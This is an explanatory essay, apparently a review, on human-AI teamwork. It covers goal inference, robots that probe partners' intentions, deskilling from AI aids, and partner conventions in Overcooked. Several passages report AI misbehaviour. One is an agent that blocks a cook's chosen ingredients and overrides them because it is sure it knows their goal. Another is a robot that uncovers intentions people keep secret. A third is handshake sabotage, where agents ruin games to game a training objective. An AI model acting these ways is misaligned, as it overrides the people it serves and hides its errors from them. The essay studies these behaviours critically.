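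Habit makes the result less clear. Suppose the 0.7 consists of 0.5 for ignorance and 0.2 for habit, and 30% of the cooks with a habit would switch when told. The probability of a different goal then rises only to 0.59 if the cook stays with onions, because some cooks stay with onions out of habit even after being told. The agent would need another test, such as putting a tomato within easy reach, which should affect a habit more than a firm preference.

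### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem remains even if the observer knows what a person would do in every situation. They divide the explanation of behaviour into two hidden parts. The reward function $R$ is what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy:

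$$\text{planner}(R) = \pi_H$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. The onion cook could want onion soup and act competently to get it. They could also want tomato soup and reliably do the opposite of what would get it, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine.

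Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the stranger ones. Given a description of the policy, it takes only a few more lines of code to describe a person who wants nothing and follows it. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds almost nothing to the description, so an explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. A sensible account of a real person is probably longer because it has to specify their particular biases, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

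This result is consistent with the calculation above, in which a single conversation raised the probability of a different goal to 0.79. The theorem also covers what the person does after hearing about the bonus, but the calculation added the assumption that most people who want a bonus will go after it once they know about it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative". It concerns what counts as sensible behaviour, and observation alone can't supply it.

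In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if his is stronger, and she decides to match his bet. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. An observer could find out which by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards. This is like telling the cook about the bonus, and it also assumes that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows.

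### Adding assumptions about mistakes

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, examined how few assumptions a system needs to infer what a person wants. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that attributes the delay to a taste for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

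Their first assumption was that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough on its own, because someone who seeks a goal and always reaches it behaves identically to someone who tries to avoid it and always fails. So they also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the observer already knows what they want in some of the tasks. With simulated people, learning the biases from data sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that learned them planned so inaccurately that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

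If an observer knows a person's bias, the person's mistakes can be useful evidence of what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a sensible person moves away from a hole whatever they want, and so reveals nothing about their preferences. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward they consider larger, and so reveals which one that is.

Much of the earlier work assumes that people make random errors, with worse choices being less likely. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people's errors are more consistent than this. They imagine a commuter who has taken route A for four days although route B is shorter. A model with random errors still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's mistake as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign a probability to each complete way of behaving:

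$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average and $\beta$ sets how strongly people favour better policies. The model then updates these probabilities as it watches. For a simplified version, suppose that 60% of commuters always take B, 10% always take A, and 30% choose at random among three routes. After four days on route A, the probability that this commuter always takes it rises from 10% to 96%.

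In three Overcooked kitchens, the model with random errors predicted people's next actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one that had learned from many recordings of people, after seeing less than three minutes of the current player's game. It also made a better training partner for an agent that then worked with a simulated person. But giving that agent a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference, so better prediction didn't clearly lead to better adaptation to the individual.

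The model can't help with the onion cook because it assumes the person's reward is known. If the commuter prefers route A for its view of the river, the model predicts their route correctly but still counts the choice as an error.

### Partners with hidden preferences

Yu and colleagues made the opposite assumption in the kitchen described earlier, where tomatoes are far away and a tomato lover fetches them anyway. They trained 36 simulated partners, each with its own hidden reward. One might earn 10 points for putting a tomato in the pot, and another might lose 10 for delivering soup. They kept the 18 that behaved most differently, added 18 partners that pursued the ordinary score, and trained a new agent with all of them.

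Yu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would make it the player's best choice. Their method can therefore explain any quirk in how a person plays as a preference, whereas Laidlaw and Dragan's method treats it as an error.

The new agent was still trained to maximise the ordinary score. Mixed soup earns nothing, so the best option with a partner who brings only tomatoes is to help make tomato soup, and the agent learned to do this. Paired with a program that brought only tomatoes, it scored 278 points, while three agents trained without such partners scored between 16 and 23.

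When twelve volunteers played in this kitchen, aiming for the highest score they could get, the new agent scored no higher than the others. It averaged about 319 points and the others between 322 and 336, differences much smaller than the usual variation between games. But only the new agent ever added tomatoes to a pot that someone had started filling with them, and the volunteers generally agreed that it was the best partner. Yu and colleagues consider such feedback more important than the score, which doesn't reflect whether an agent lets people cook what they like.

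An agent like this goes along with the cook's choice of tomatoes whether the cook prefers them or doesn't know that onions are quicker, so it doesn't need to tell the two cases apart. If the cook doesn't know, the pair will keep making the slower soup. To steer an uninformed cook without overriding one who likes tomatoes, the agent has to find out which one it is working with.

### Planning for a revealing moment

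Ghose and colleagues built a robot to find out people's goals. It steers them towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next.

The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each one, a set of ways in which a person might pursue it. Averaging over those ways gives the probability of each next action, $\bar\pi_g$. The researchers define how revealing a situation $s$ is by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

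$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\left(\bar\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \bar\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a person may be making salad or stew. Both recipes need kale, so fetching it doesn't reveal which one the person is making. But if 90% of salad makers would next put the kale in a bowl and 90% of stew makers would put it in a pan, $D$ is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the team's examples, the robot finishes gathering the shared ingredients but leaves the kale alone, so that the person has to choose between the bowl and the pan.

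The two take turns. Before each of its turns, the robot looks four moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each point, which gives up to 625 sequences. It scores each sequence on how useful the robot's actions would be across many recipes and how much the sequence would change its beliefs about the recipe. It then takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, sees what the person does, updates its beliefs and plans again.

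The steering depends on a rule that nobody may repeat an action. If five recipes are still possible and all of them need water, the robot collects the water, a job somebody had to do anyway. That leaves the person with fewer choices, and sooner or later they have to fetch something that only one or two of the recipes need.

### The cooking and hide-and-seek tests

In the cooking task, the person was making one of 30 dishes, which were variations on pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. A dish took 18.7 steps on average if neither partner wasted any. Ghose and colleagues compared their robot with three others in simulation, running every recipe three times:

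| Robot | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.70 |
| Seeks the most information about the goal | 7.02 |
| Earlier version that ignores past actions | 9.46 |
| Updates its beliefs and helps with the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

The full method usually made its last wrong guess around the middle of the task. It did worse when the researchers removed either part of its scoring rule. With only the preference for widely useful actions, it predicted the recipe well but avoided the specific jobs needed to finish the dish. It wasted fewer steps with only the preference for actions that would change its beliefs, but it predicted the recipe poorly.

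These figures show how well the method works when its model of people is correct. The simulated person followed valid sequences for a recipe on the robot's list, and the researchers trained the robot's goal predictor on the same kind of sequences. The method assumes that people are rational, make no mistakes and never change their goal. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They remove the problem of the onion cook because the robot can only conclude that someone who picks up an onion, even by mistake, is making something with onions.

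The team also tried the method on a real robot arm, with one of the researchers as the cook and no recruited participants. These tests show that the system works on physical equipment, but not how other people would respond to it. The cook had to describe each action aloud because the robot couldn't recognise the actions by sight, so the cook could have named the dish instead. Ghose and colleagues reply that speech isn't always practical, and that a request for oatmeal doesn't specify the toppings or the order of work.

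Their other task was hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, an autonomous seeker and a hider controlled by a person. The hider follows a secret route and turns aside when it spots the seeker. The seeker shows itself to push the hider towards a place where the possible routes diverge, then moves out of sight. The hider then resumes its route, which reveals which one it is following. With a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker took 27 timesteps on average to catch it over 30 trials. A seeker that explored at random took 39 timesteps longer, and one that only tried to get close took 24 longer.

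### What probing costs the person

In the simulated kitchen, finding out what the person wanted took less than one extra step per dish. Keeping the number this low depends on having plenty of work that is useful whatever the person's goal. A pair with only two jobs left may have no harmless way to test a guess. The cook also loses some freedom to choose the order of the work, and none of the cooking tests measured whether people would mind.

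Hide-and-seek raises a different concern, because the same method reveals a route that the hider is trying to keep secret. People at work may also have reasons for not revealing what they intend, and a robot that probes their intentions through its actions gives them no chance to decline.

In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), 10 participants filled in a questionnaire before working with a robot. They generally trusted it with simple tasks but were significantly less willing to collaborate with it, apparently because they doubted that it would understand their intentions. A robot that identified their goals correctly might reassure them, but it might not if it seemed to be testing them.

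Probing can also affect the evidence it is meant to collect. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) points out that a car that talks to its driver and adjusts to the replies helps to shape the behaviour it observes, so what it can infer from that behaviour depends on how it prompted it. Similarly, a cook who notices that the robot always takes the water may start leaving it for the robot, which would then learn less about the recipe from seeing the cook choose another job. In the earlier *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car learned more about a driver by probing than by watching, but the simulated driver never adapted to the car, so this problem could not arise.

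Asking people directly is often easier, and it lets a robot learn about actions it shouldn't try. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studied how people want a robot to carry a mug of coffee near a laptop and a person. The study showed the movements in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real robot would be unsafe without a filter, and with a filter people would never see a bad movement to reject. A robot that acts to find out what people want has the same problem, because the most informative action may be one that nobody should have to experience.

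### When the guess is wrong

The real-robot tests show that committing to a goal too early can waste steps. When the goal was a kale and tomato smoothie, the robot that helped with the most likely recipe poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender and added lettuce. It added 10 extra steps to the pair's work, compared with one for the full method. The robot that sought the most information fetched an onion and added seven. With all three of the other robots, the human did most of the work.

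The full method also made mistakes. When the researcher was making a nut and chocolate parfait, the robot fetched strawberries and blueberries for a similar dish, which added three steps. The error was fairly harmless because fetching fruit doesn't spoil a parfait. Choosing widely useful actions similarly limits the harm from a wrong guess, since water is still useful if the robot is wrong about the soup.

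A robot can also infer its partner's goal correctly and then be wrong when the goal changes. An earlier paper, *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), describes a robot mixing mortar for a bricklayer when rain forces the crew indoors to put up drywall, so any more mortar would be wasted. The paper's method tracks which of the person's past actions could still belong to a single goal. If no combination fits, the robot infers that the goal has changed and looks for the past actions most likely to remain useful. It found the new goal faster than the comparison methods did. But the robot can mistake a slip for a change of mind. If someone making a salad reaches for chocolate by mistake, the robot may start helping with dessert.

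These errors are visible because the wrong food arrives and the person does something else, but an agent that is wrong about whether its partner has made a mistake may never find out. The arm that cleared bottles from a table was certain which bottle was better, so it could interpret a refusal only as stubbornness. That kind of certainty is risky because, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, an agent that believes it knows what people want, and that they pursue it badly, will expect to gain by overriding them.

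Blocking the onions makes the error even harder to detect. If every cook switches to tomatoes when the onions are out of reach, the probability the agent assigns to a different goal stays at 0.3, however often it blocks them. The score rises, and the agent gets no evidence that some of its partners wanted onion soup. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same problem in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. An agent that tells the cook about the bonus can still discover its error, because the cook is free to fetch another onion.

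## What happens to attention and skill when the machine leads

An agent that raises the team's score can leave its human partner better or worse at the job. A cook who follows a good agent's lead may learn why passing onions is quicker, or may stop thinking about where the onions need to go, and the team could score the same either way. The most direct way to tell these outcomes apart is a removal test, which measures what the person can do without the machine. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Sheng and Paleja ran one, so much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as flying and medicine.

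### When the machine's share rises or falls

Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence on Human-AI Teams*, varied how much influence an AI teammate had over shared resources, which are things that several team members need to do their part, like the ball in football. People's own performance could stop improving if the AI's influence grew over time, but they could be encouraged to improve if it shrank.

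Influence in this experiment means control over the resource, whatever the AI uses it for, so it is broader than steering. But a machine that leads can easily take a growing share of control. Under Mörtl and colleagues' continuous rule, for example, the table-moving robot increased its effort for as long as the person went along.

A player's score can stay flat while their skill improves, because an AI teammate that controls more of the resource leaves the player fewer chances to score. For example, a player might get 70 chances in the first session and convert half of them, for 35 points. If the AI leaves only 50 chances in the last session and the player converts 70% of them, the score is still 35. Another player, whose AI gradually steps back, might go from 50 chances to 70 and convert half each time, raising their score from 25 to 35 without any gain in skill. A final session in which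 both players get the same number of chances would show who had learned more.

People also felt a greater cognitive workload with a highly influential AI, even though it was doing more of the work. They may have needed effort to keep up with a situation the AI kept changing. These effects on performance and workload did not consistently affect whether people accepted the AI, so a questionnaire about acceptance could miss someone whose progress has stalled.

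*Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, by Flathmann and McNeese, reports an experiment with 60 people, which found that people actively adapt to their AI teammates even when those teammates change. A designer who changes the AI's share of the work should therefore expect people to change how they work too.

### Losing track of the task

A person who follows a machine can lose skill and situational awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening in the task and what will happen next. They can regain awareness by looking around for a while, but they need practice to recover a lost skill.

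Engineers call the combined effect the out-of-the-loop problem. People who oversee an automated system are slow or clumsy when they suddenly have to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in a navigation task that people did with an expert system, a program designed to reproduce a specialist's decisions. When the system failed, people with low situational awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on their level of control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in the machine's decisions instead of working out their own.

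The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists three causes of low awareness: trouble staying vigilant and judging how far to trust the machine, poor feedback from the machine about what it is doing, and lower engagement as the machine does more. A robot probably gives better feedback than a program on a screen, since someone carrying a table with it can feel where the table is going. But a person who lets the robot lead could still become disengaged.

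Leaving one important decision to the person may help. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) compared manual control, partial automation and full automation in a flight task. In the partial version, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Tracking was significantly more accurate with either kind of automation than under manual control. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full.

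How much this matters depends on how often the machine fails and what a slow response costs. Suppose a team earns 12 points a round with a machine that does nearly everything and 10 with one that leaves the person some of the decisions. When the first machine fails, the person reacts too slowly and the team loses 40 points. When the second fails, the person takes over and the team still earns 6. If $f$ is the chance of failure in each round, the first machine is better only if

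$$12(1-f) - 40f > 10(1-f) + 6f$$

which is true when $f$ is below 1 in 24. A study in which the machine never fails would always favour the first.

A robot that assigns jobs to a team raises the same problem, because the person may not know the plan well enough to take it over. Studies of such robots tend to report the team's efficiency and people's opinions. According to the survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), Gombolay and colleagues found that a robot that put people's preferences first made a better impression but reduced the team's efficiency. Neither measure shows whether the person could have run the job without the robot.

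### Doctors with and without an AI aid

The best field evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In some clinics, an AI system draws a box around suspected polyps on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without this kind of system at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one fewer patient in every 17 with an adenoma found. But the study had no comparison group, so a change in patient mix or season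 might explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to a full removal test. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

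| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the AI system. After its removal, their combined rate was still above the starting level, largely because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the last phase. If each doctor had returned to their original rate, the combined rate would have been 35.8%, almost exactly what Pedersen and colleagues observed. Their analysis, which adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, also found no lasting change (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

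The experienced doctors didn't lose their skill either, but they had not gained anything from the system. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If these doctors paid it little attention, they had few chances to become dependent on it. They could also still have had a modest loss, since the confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

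Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies when researchers measured the ones done without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. A habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear might last only as long as the doctor keeps seeing boxes. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on, which might be how such a habit starts. The Norwegian study could easily have missed a brief loss of skill, because the experienced doctors' procedures in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after their procedures with AI.

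The less experienced doctors got no better at finding polyps between the first and last phases, even though their procedures in those phases were about 17 months apart on average. The AI may have slowed their learning, as the growing influence of Flathmann and colleagues' AI teammate seemed to do. Or they may have had little left to learn, since an earlier study found that trainees' detection rates stayed flat after their first 300 colonoscopies. Comparing them with similar doctors who never used the system would have settled this.

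A polyp detector is also very different from a steering teammate. The doctor leads throughout, and the system only suggests where to look. It has no plan for the doctor, doesn't move the camera and doesn't adjust to how the doctor responds. Like a robot that leads, though, it takes over part of the work of noticing things. A robot that also chose where to go next would take over more, so people might lose more skill with it. But a person steered towards a better method still has to carry it out, which gives them practice that a spectator wouldn't get.

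### Learning the task or learning the partner

In research on AI advice, a meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* and argued that most had given people no chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and it never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with such feedback. An October 2026 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, presents the earlier conclusion as too pessimistic.

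Berger and colleagues measured how far each team scored above or below its better member, in units of standard deviation:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |

The evidence for a difference is tentative across all the studies but stronger in those with explanations, where the estimated gap was 0.60 (95% credible interval 0 to 0.94). Without feedback, explanations were associated with clearly worse results. An explanation can make bad advice convincing, and people can't find out that the advice was bad unless they see the outcome.

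None of the studies varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for several study characteristics one at a time, the direction of the results stayed the same. The finding is still relevant to steering because many steered partners get no useful feedback. The people who turned a table on a screen never saw whether facing the door helped the robot leave the room, so they couldn't learn whether the robot had been right.

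But a better team score could come from learning about the partner instead of the task. Suppose someone gets 70% of cases right alone and the AI gets 80%. With feedback, the person learns which cases to leave to the AI, and together they reach 85%. That 5-point gain over the AI alone would be the same whether the person, working alone again, got 75%, 70% or 60%. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This skill is valuable, but only while the AI is available.

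The gains may not last for the team either. Texas McCombs' *AI: Not Always a Team Player* describes simulations by Anderson, Figge and Lewis in which AI sped up a team's learning at first but could later lead to decline. The team's shared knowledge shrank, and individuals then learned more slowly. The simulations drew on earlier work with software engineering teams, but their results depend on the researchers' assumptions and were not observed in a real team.

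### Steering as teaching

Some steering is meant to improve the person's skills. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, considered people who operate a robot remotely. A new operator has expectations about how the robot will respond, called an internal model, and updates them by acting and seeing what happens. Because the robot's behaviour affects what the operator sees, the researchers had it plan with a model of how people learn, so that it could choose actions that would make the person a better operator.

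A simplified example shows why this differs from ordinary help. Suppose a robot arm coasts for 10 cm after the operator lets go of the joystick, but the operator expects 2 cm. After each move, the operator shifts their expectation $m$ halfway towards the distance they saw, $o$:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + 0.5\,(o - m)$$

The robot can brake to hide some or all of the unexpected distance. After four moves of practice, the researchers switch this help off:

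| How much the robot hides | Total error in practice (cm) | Expected coasting distance afterwards (cm) | Error on first move alone (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Half | 10.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| None | 15 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The robot that hides every error produces the best joint performance but teaches the operator nothing. In this example, the operator has to see a total of 16 cm of error before their expectation is right, and the robot's help only changes whether they see it in practice or later, when they are alone. A robot should therefore let people make mistakes while mistakes do little harm, and keep hiding those that could break something.

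The robot will do this only if its objective counts what happens after it leaves. One way to write such an objective is

$$J_{\text{together}} + w\,J_{\text{alone}}$$

where the first term is the team reward during practice, the second is the person's later performance without the robot, and $w$ is the weight the designer gives to it. With $w = 0$, the robot in the example would hide every error. Most of the steering agents described so far have no second term, so any teaching they do is accidental.

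Li, Carboni and colleagues' training robot helped less as people improved. In Flathmann and colleagues' experiment, the machine's shrinking influence similarly encouraged people. The long-term effects of training with such partners remain uncertain.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) reports an international study of strategies that machines had discovered and people would be unlikely to find themselves. Under certain conditions, people adopted these strategies and retained them. Ideally, when a steering agent finds a better convention, its human teammates would learn and retain it in the same way.

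### Taking the machine away

A good removal test needs more than a session alone at the end. The researchers should first measure each person alone, then assign people at random to practise with the steering machine, with one that only adapts, or without a machine. Everyone then does the task alone again. The machine's lasting effect is the change in its own group minus the change in the group that practised without one:

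$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{machine}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no machine}}$$

Suppose people who worked with the machine improve from 50 points to 58, while those who practised without it improve from 50 to 65. The machine then reduced its partners' progress by 7 points, although their 8-point gain alone would look like successful teaching. Comparing them with the group that had the adapting machine shows whether the steering was responsible or whether any machine would have had the same effect.

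The timing of a test also affects what it measures. If the machine stops in the middle of a task, as the expert system did in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the person's performance depends on both awareness and skill. If the person starts a new task alone, they can follow it from the beginning, so a poor result points to a lack of skill. Another test some weeks later would show whether a loss or gain fades, as the loss may have done among the Norwegian doctors.

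Some tasks, such as making soup in a divided Overcooked kitchen, require a partner. For these tasks, researchers would have to give everyone the same unfamiliar partner, which would also test how well habits carry over from one partner to another.

The test should also cover each part of the job separately. If a robot steers a cook away from making salad and towards plating the main course, the cook will probably get better at plating and may get worse at making salad. This division of labour is sensible while the robot is there to make the salad. Any loss of skill matters more if the cook is likely to have to make salad without the robot.

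## Habits formed with one AI partner and what happens with the next

Some of what a person learns from working with a machine applies with any partner, such as how many onions go into a soup. Other habits, such as leaving onions at the left end of the counter, work only with a partner who looks for them there. Partners who adapt to each other can develop many of these partner-specific conventions. If a machine has steered someone into them, that person's next partner may not share them.

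### Why two good players can fail together

Suppose two agents are learning to pass onions across a counter. At first they put onions down anywhere. By chance, one leaves an onion at the left end just as the other walks past, and the pair earns points. Both become a little more likely to use the left end, which makes using it more likely to earn points, and soon they never use the right end. In another training run, a second pair happens to settle on the right end.

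Researchers can detect this with cross-play, which means pairing agents that trained separately. If the two conventions are equally good but completely incompatible, the scores look like this:

| | Partner from the left-end pair | Partner from the right-end pair |
|---|---|---|
| Player from the left-end pair | 100 | 0 |
| Player from the right-end pair | 0 | 100 |

Each pair always scores 100 during training, so neither sees any sign of the problem. The designers can't solve it by keeping the better convention, because the two are equally good. If there were ten such conventions and a new partner were equally likely to use any of them, a player who knew only one would average 10 points.

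In a competitive game, wrong expectations about the other player don't hurt an agent in this way. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent facing an opponent picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it aims for a shared payoff of 8 but gets 1 when its partner doesn't make the best move.

The same thing can happen in Overcooked. Suppose the pot needs one more onion and the person is well placed to fetch it, but is about to get a plate instead. An agent that expects perfect play also keeps heading for the plates, so nobody brings the onion. In the 2019 experiments, self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with a simulated person they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The pattern was weaker with real people.

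Carroll and colleagues also mention Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on each other's hints. Agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that their partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

### Preparing an agent for other people's habits

One remedy is to have the agent learn the rules of the task separately from each partner's habits, or conventions. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) describes such an agent. When it does a familiar task with a new partner, it reuses what it knows about the rules and learns only that partner's conventions. It keeps the conventions when it starts a similar task with a familiar partner, much as old friends coordinate well in a sport that is new to them.

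This second use depends on partners carrying their conventions from one task to the next. The researchers studied this in people working with other people, but people may be less consistent with a machine. Only half of those who had followed the table robot's lead gave way to the same robot in the corridor.

The other remedy is to train the agent with many conventions, but they have to differ in ways that matter. Two cooks who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes to the pot are perfectly compatible. Methods that compare players action by action would count them as very different. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, use cross-play as the test instead. In simplified form, each new convention $\pi_n$ should maximise

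$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha \max_{\pi^* \in D} J(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $J$ is the team's average score, $D$ is the set of conventions found so far and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term rewards playing well with a partner who shares the convention. The second subtracts the score with the most compatible of the existing ones. With $\alpha = 1$, a convention that scores 100 with its own kind and 95 with an old one is worth only 5. One that scores 90 and 10 is worth 80, so the method prefers it even though it is slightly worse at making soup.

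Agents can exploit this objective through what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. An agent may begin each game by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from its own pair picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, which indicates a different partner, the agent sabotages the game. This lowers the cross-play score, even though the agent's way of cooking may be no different from anyone else's.

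To prevent this sabotage, researchers start some training games with a random stretch of play that mixes the agent's own partner with others. At some point, without notice, the agent starts earning points for cooperating. It can no longer use a failed handshake to judge whether sabotage will be rewarded, so it does better to play in good faith.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent on the whole collection and tested it with people in Overcooked. It exceeded human-level performance and scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with the action-by-action measure of variety. People also preferred it.

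Both remedies leave people's habits unchanged because the agent adjusts instead. A steering agent moves the person to its own convention, so the person may have to adjust when the next partner arrives.

### An AI player joins a human team

A team's routine can break down when a machine replaces one of its members. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) tested this with Dash and Dine, a one-minute game in which players grab ingredients from a table to complete recipes. The AI was the game's own computer player and was not designed to steer teammates, so the experiment shows how an unfamiliar partner affects an established team.

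Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes the experiment. Participants first played four rounds alone so that the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers then formed 110 two-person teams and paired them into "firms", with both teams in a firm playing side by side on one screen. Players had to avoid bumping into their partner's character and the other team's characters. After six rounds, the computer took over for one member of some teams, and play continued for six more rounds.

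Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients a round and people averaged 6.4. Only 3% of people did better than the AI. Yet in the first round after the AI replaced one person, teams with an AI member collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both people. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and had disappeared by the last.

According to the interview, the total loss was three ingredients per team. This is consistent with a team that normally collects about 12.8 ingredients a round (twice 6.4) and loses roughly one in the first round and half of one in each of the next four.

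The comparison with human teams understates how poorly the person and the AI worked together. If each had kept up their solo rate, they would have collected 13.9 ingredients, about 9% more than two people. By the last round, the human-AI teams had only matched the human teams, so they were still about 8% below that total. This is a rough estimate, because a crowded table slows everyone down.

The neighbouring teams, which still had two human members, also did worse in the first round after the change, and accounted for half of the drop in their firms' output. According to an earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also put new human players into some teams, because any newcomer can upset a team. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that the disruption spread to neighbouring teams only when the newcomer was an AI. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How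 AI Affects Team Performance*, people became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into each other more.

Poor coordination may not be the whole explanation. In surveys, 84% of participants preferred a human teammate, even though they earned bonuses for the team's performance. The researchers also found that people trusted their team less and made less effort when it included an AI. But the performance gap closed even as people became more suspicious of the AI as they played, which suggests that much of the early loss came from having to learn new routines.

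After gaining an AI partner, teams with weaker players suffered most, while those with the best players collected slightly more. Highly skilled players may have had routines that accommodated a new partner more easily, or attention to spare for watching it.

In their *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019) proposed testing how much depends on unspoken routines. Some players would keep the same partner for the first six rounds, while others would change partners every round. The researchers expected those who changed partners to rely more on talking, and so to cope better when an AI joined. Columbia Business School similarly suggests that written procedures could make an AI easier to bring into a team.

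AI doesn't always lower a team's performance. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later field experiment in a large organization, found that generative AI improved people's knowledge work. That kind of work doesn't require people to predict the AI's next movement.

### How people treat each other when an AI is present

An AI can also change how its human teammates talk to each other. In July 2026, Nixon, Choi and colleagues published *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a study of 33 groups of students at the University of California, Irvine. Sixteen groups consisted of two students and an AI, and the other 17 of three students. Each group had 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. The AI, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, played a fellow student named "Clever Lamarr".

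SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports the main results. The AI was the most talkative member of all 16 teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The researchers used software to measure how far each person's messages took up what others had written:

| | With an AI | Students only |
|---|---|---|
| How much students took up others' messages | 0.065 | 0.098 |
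| How much others took up students' messages | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Students' sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two differences are large, at about a third. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, but students in the AI groups also reported significantly lower status, meaning they felt voice and influence were less equally shared. The effect didn't grow during the conversation and seems to have been there from the start.

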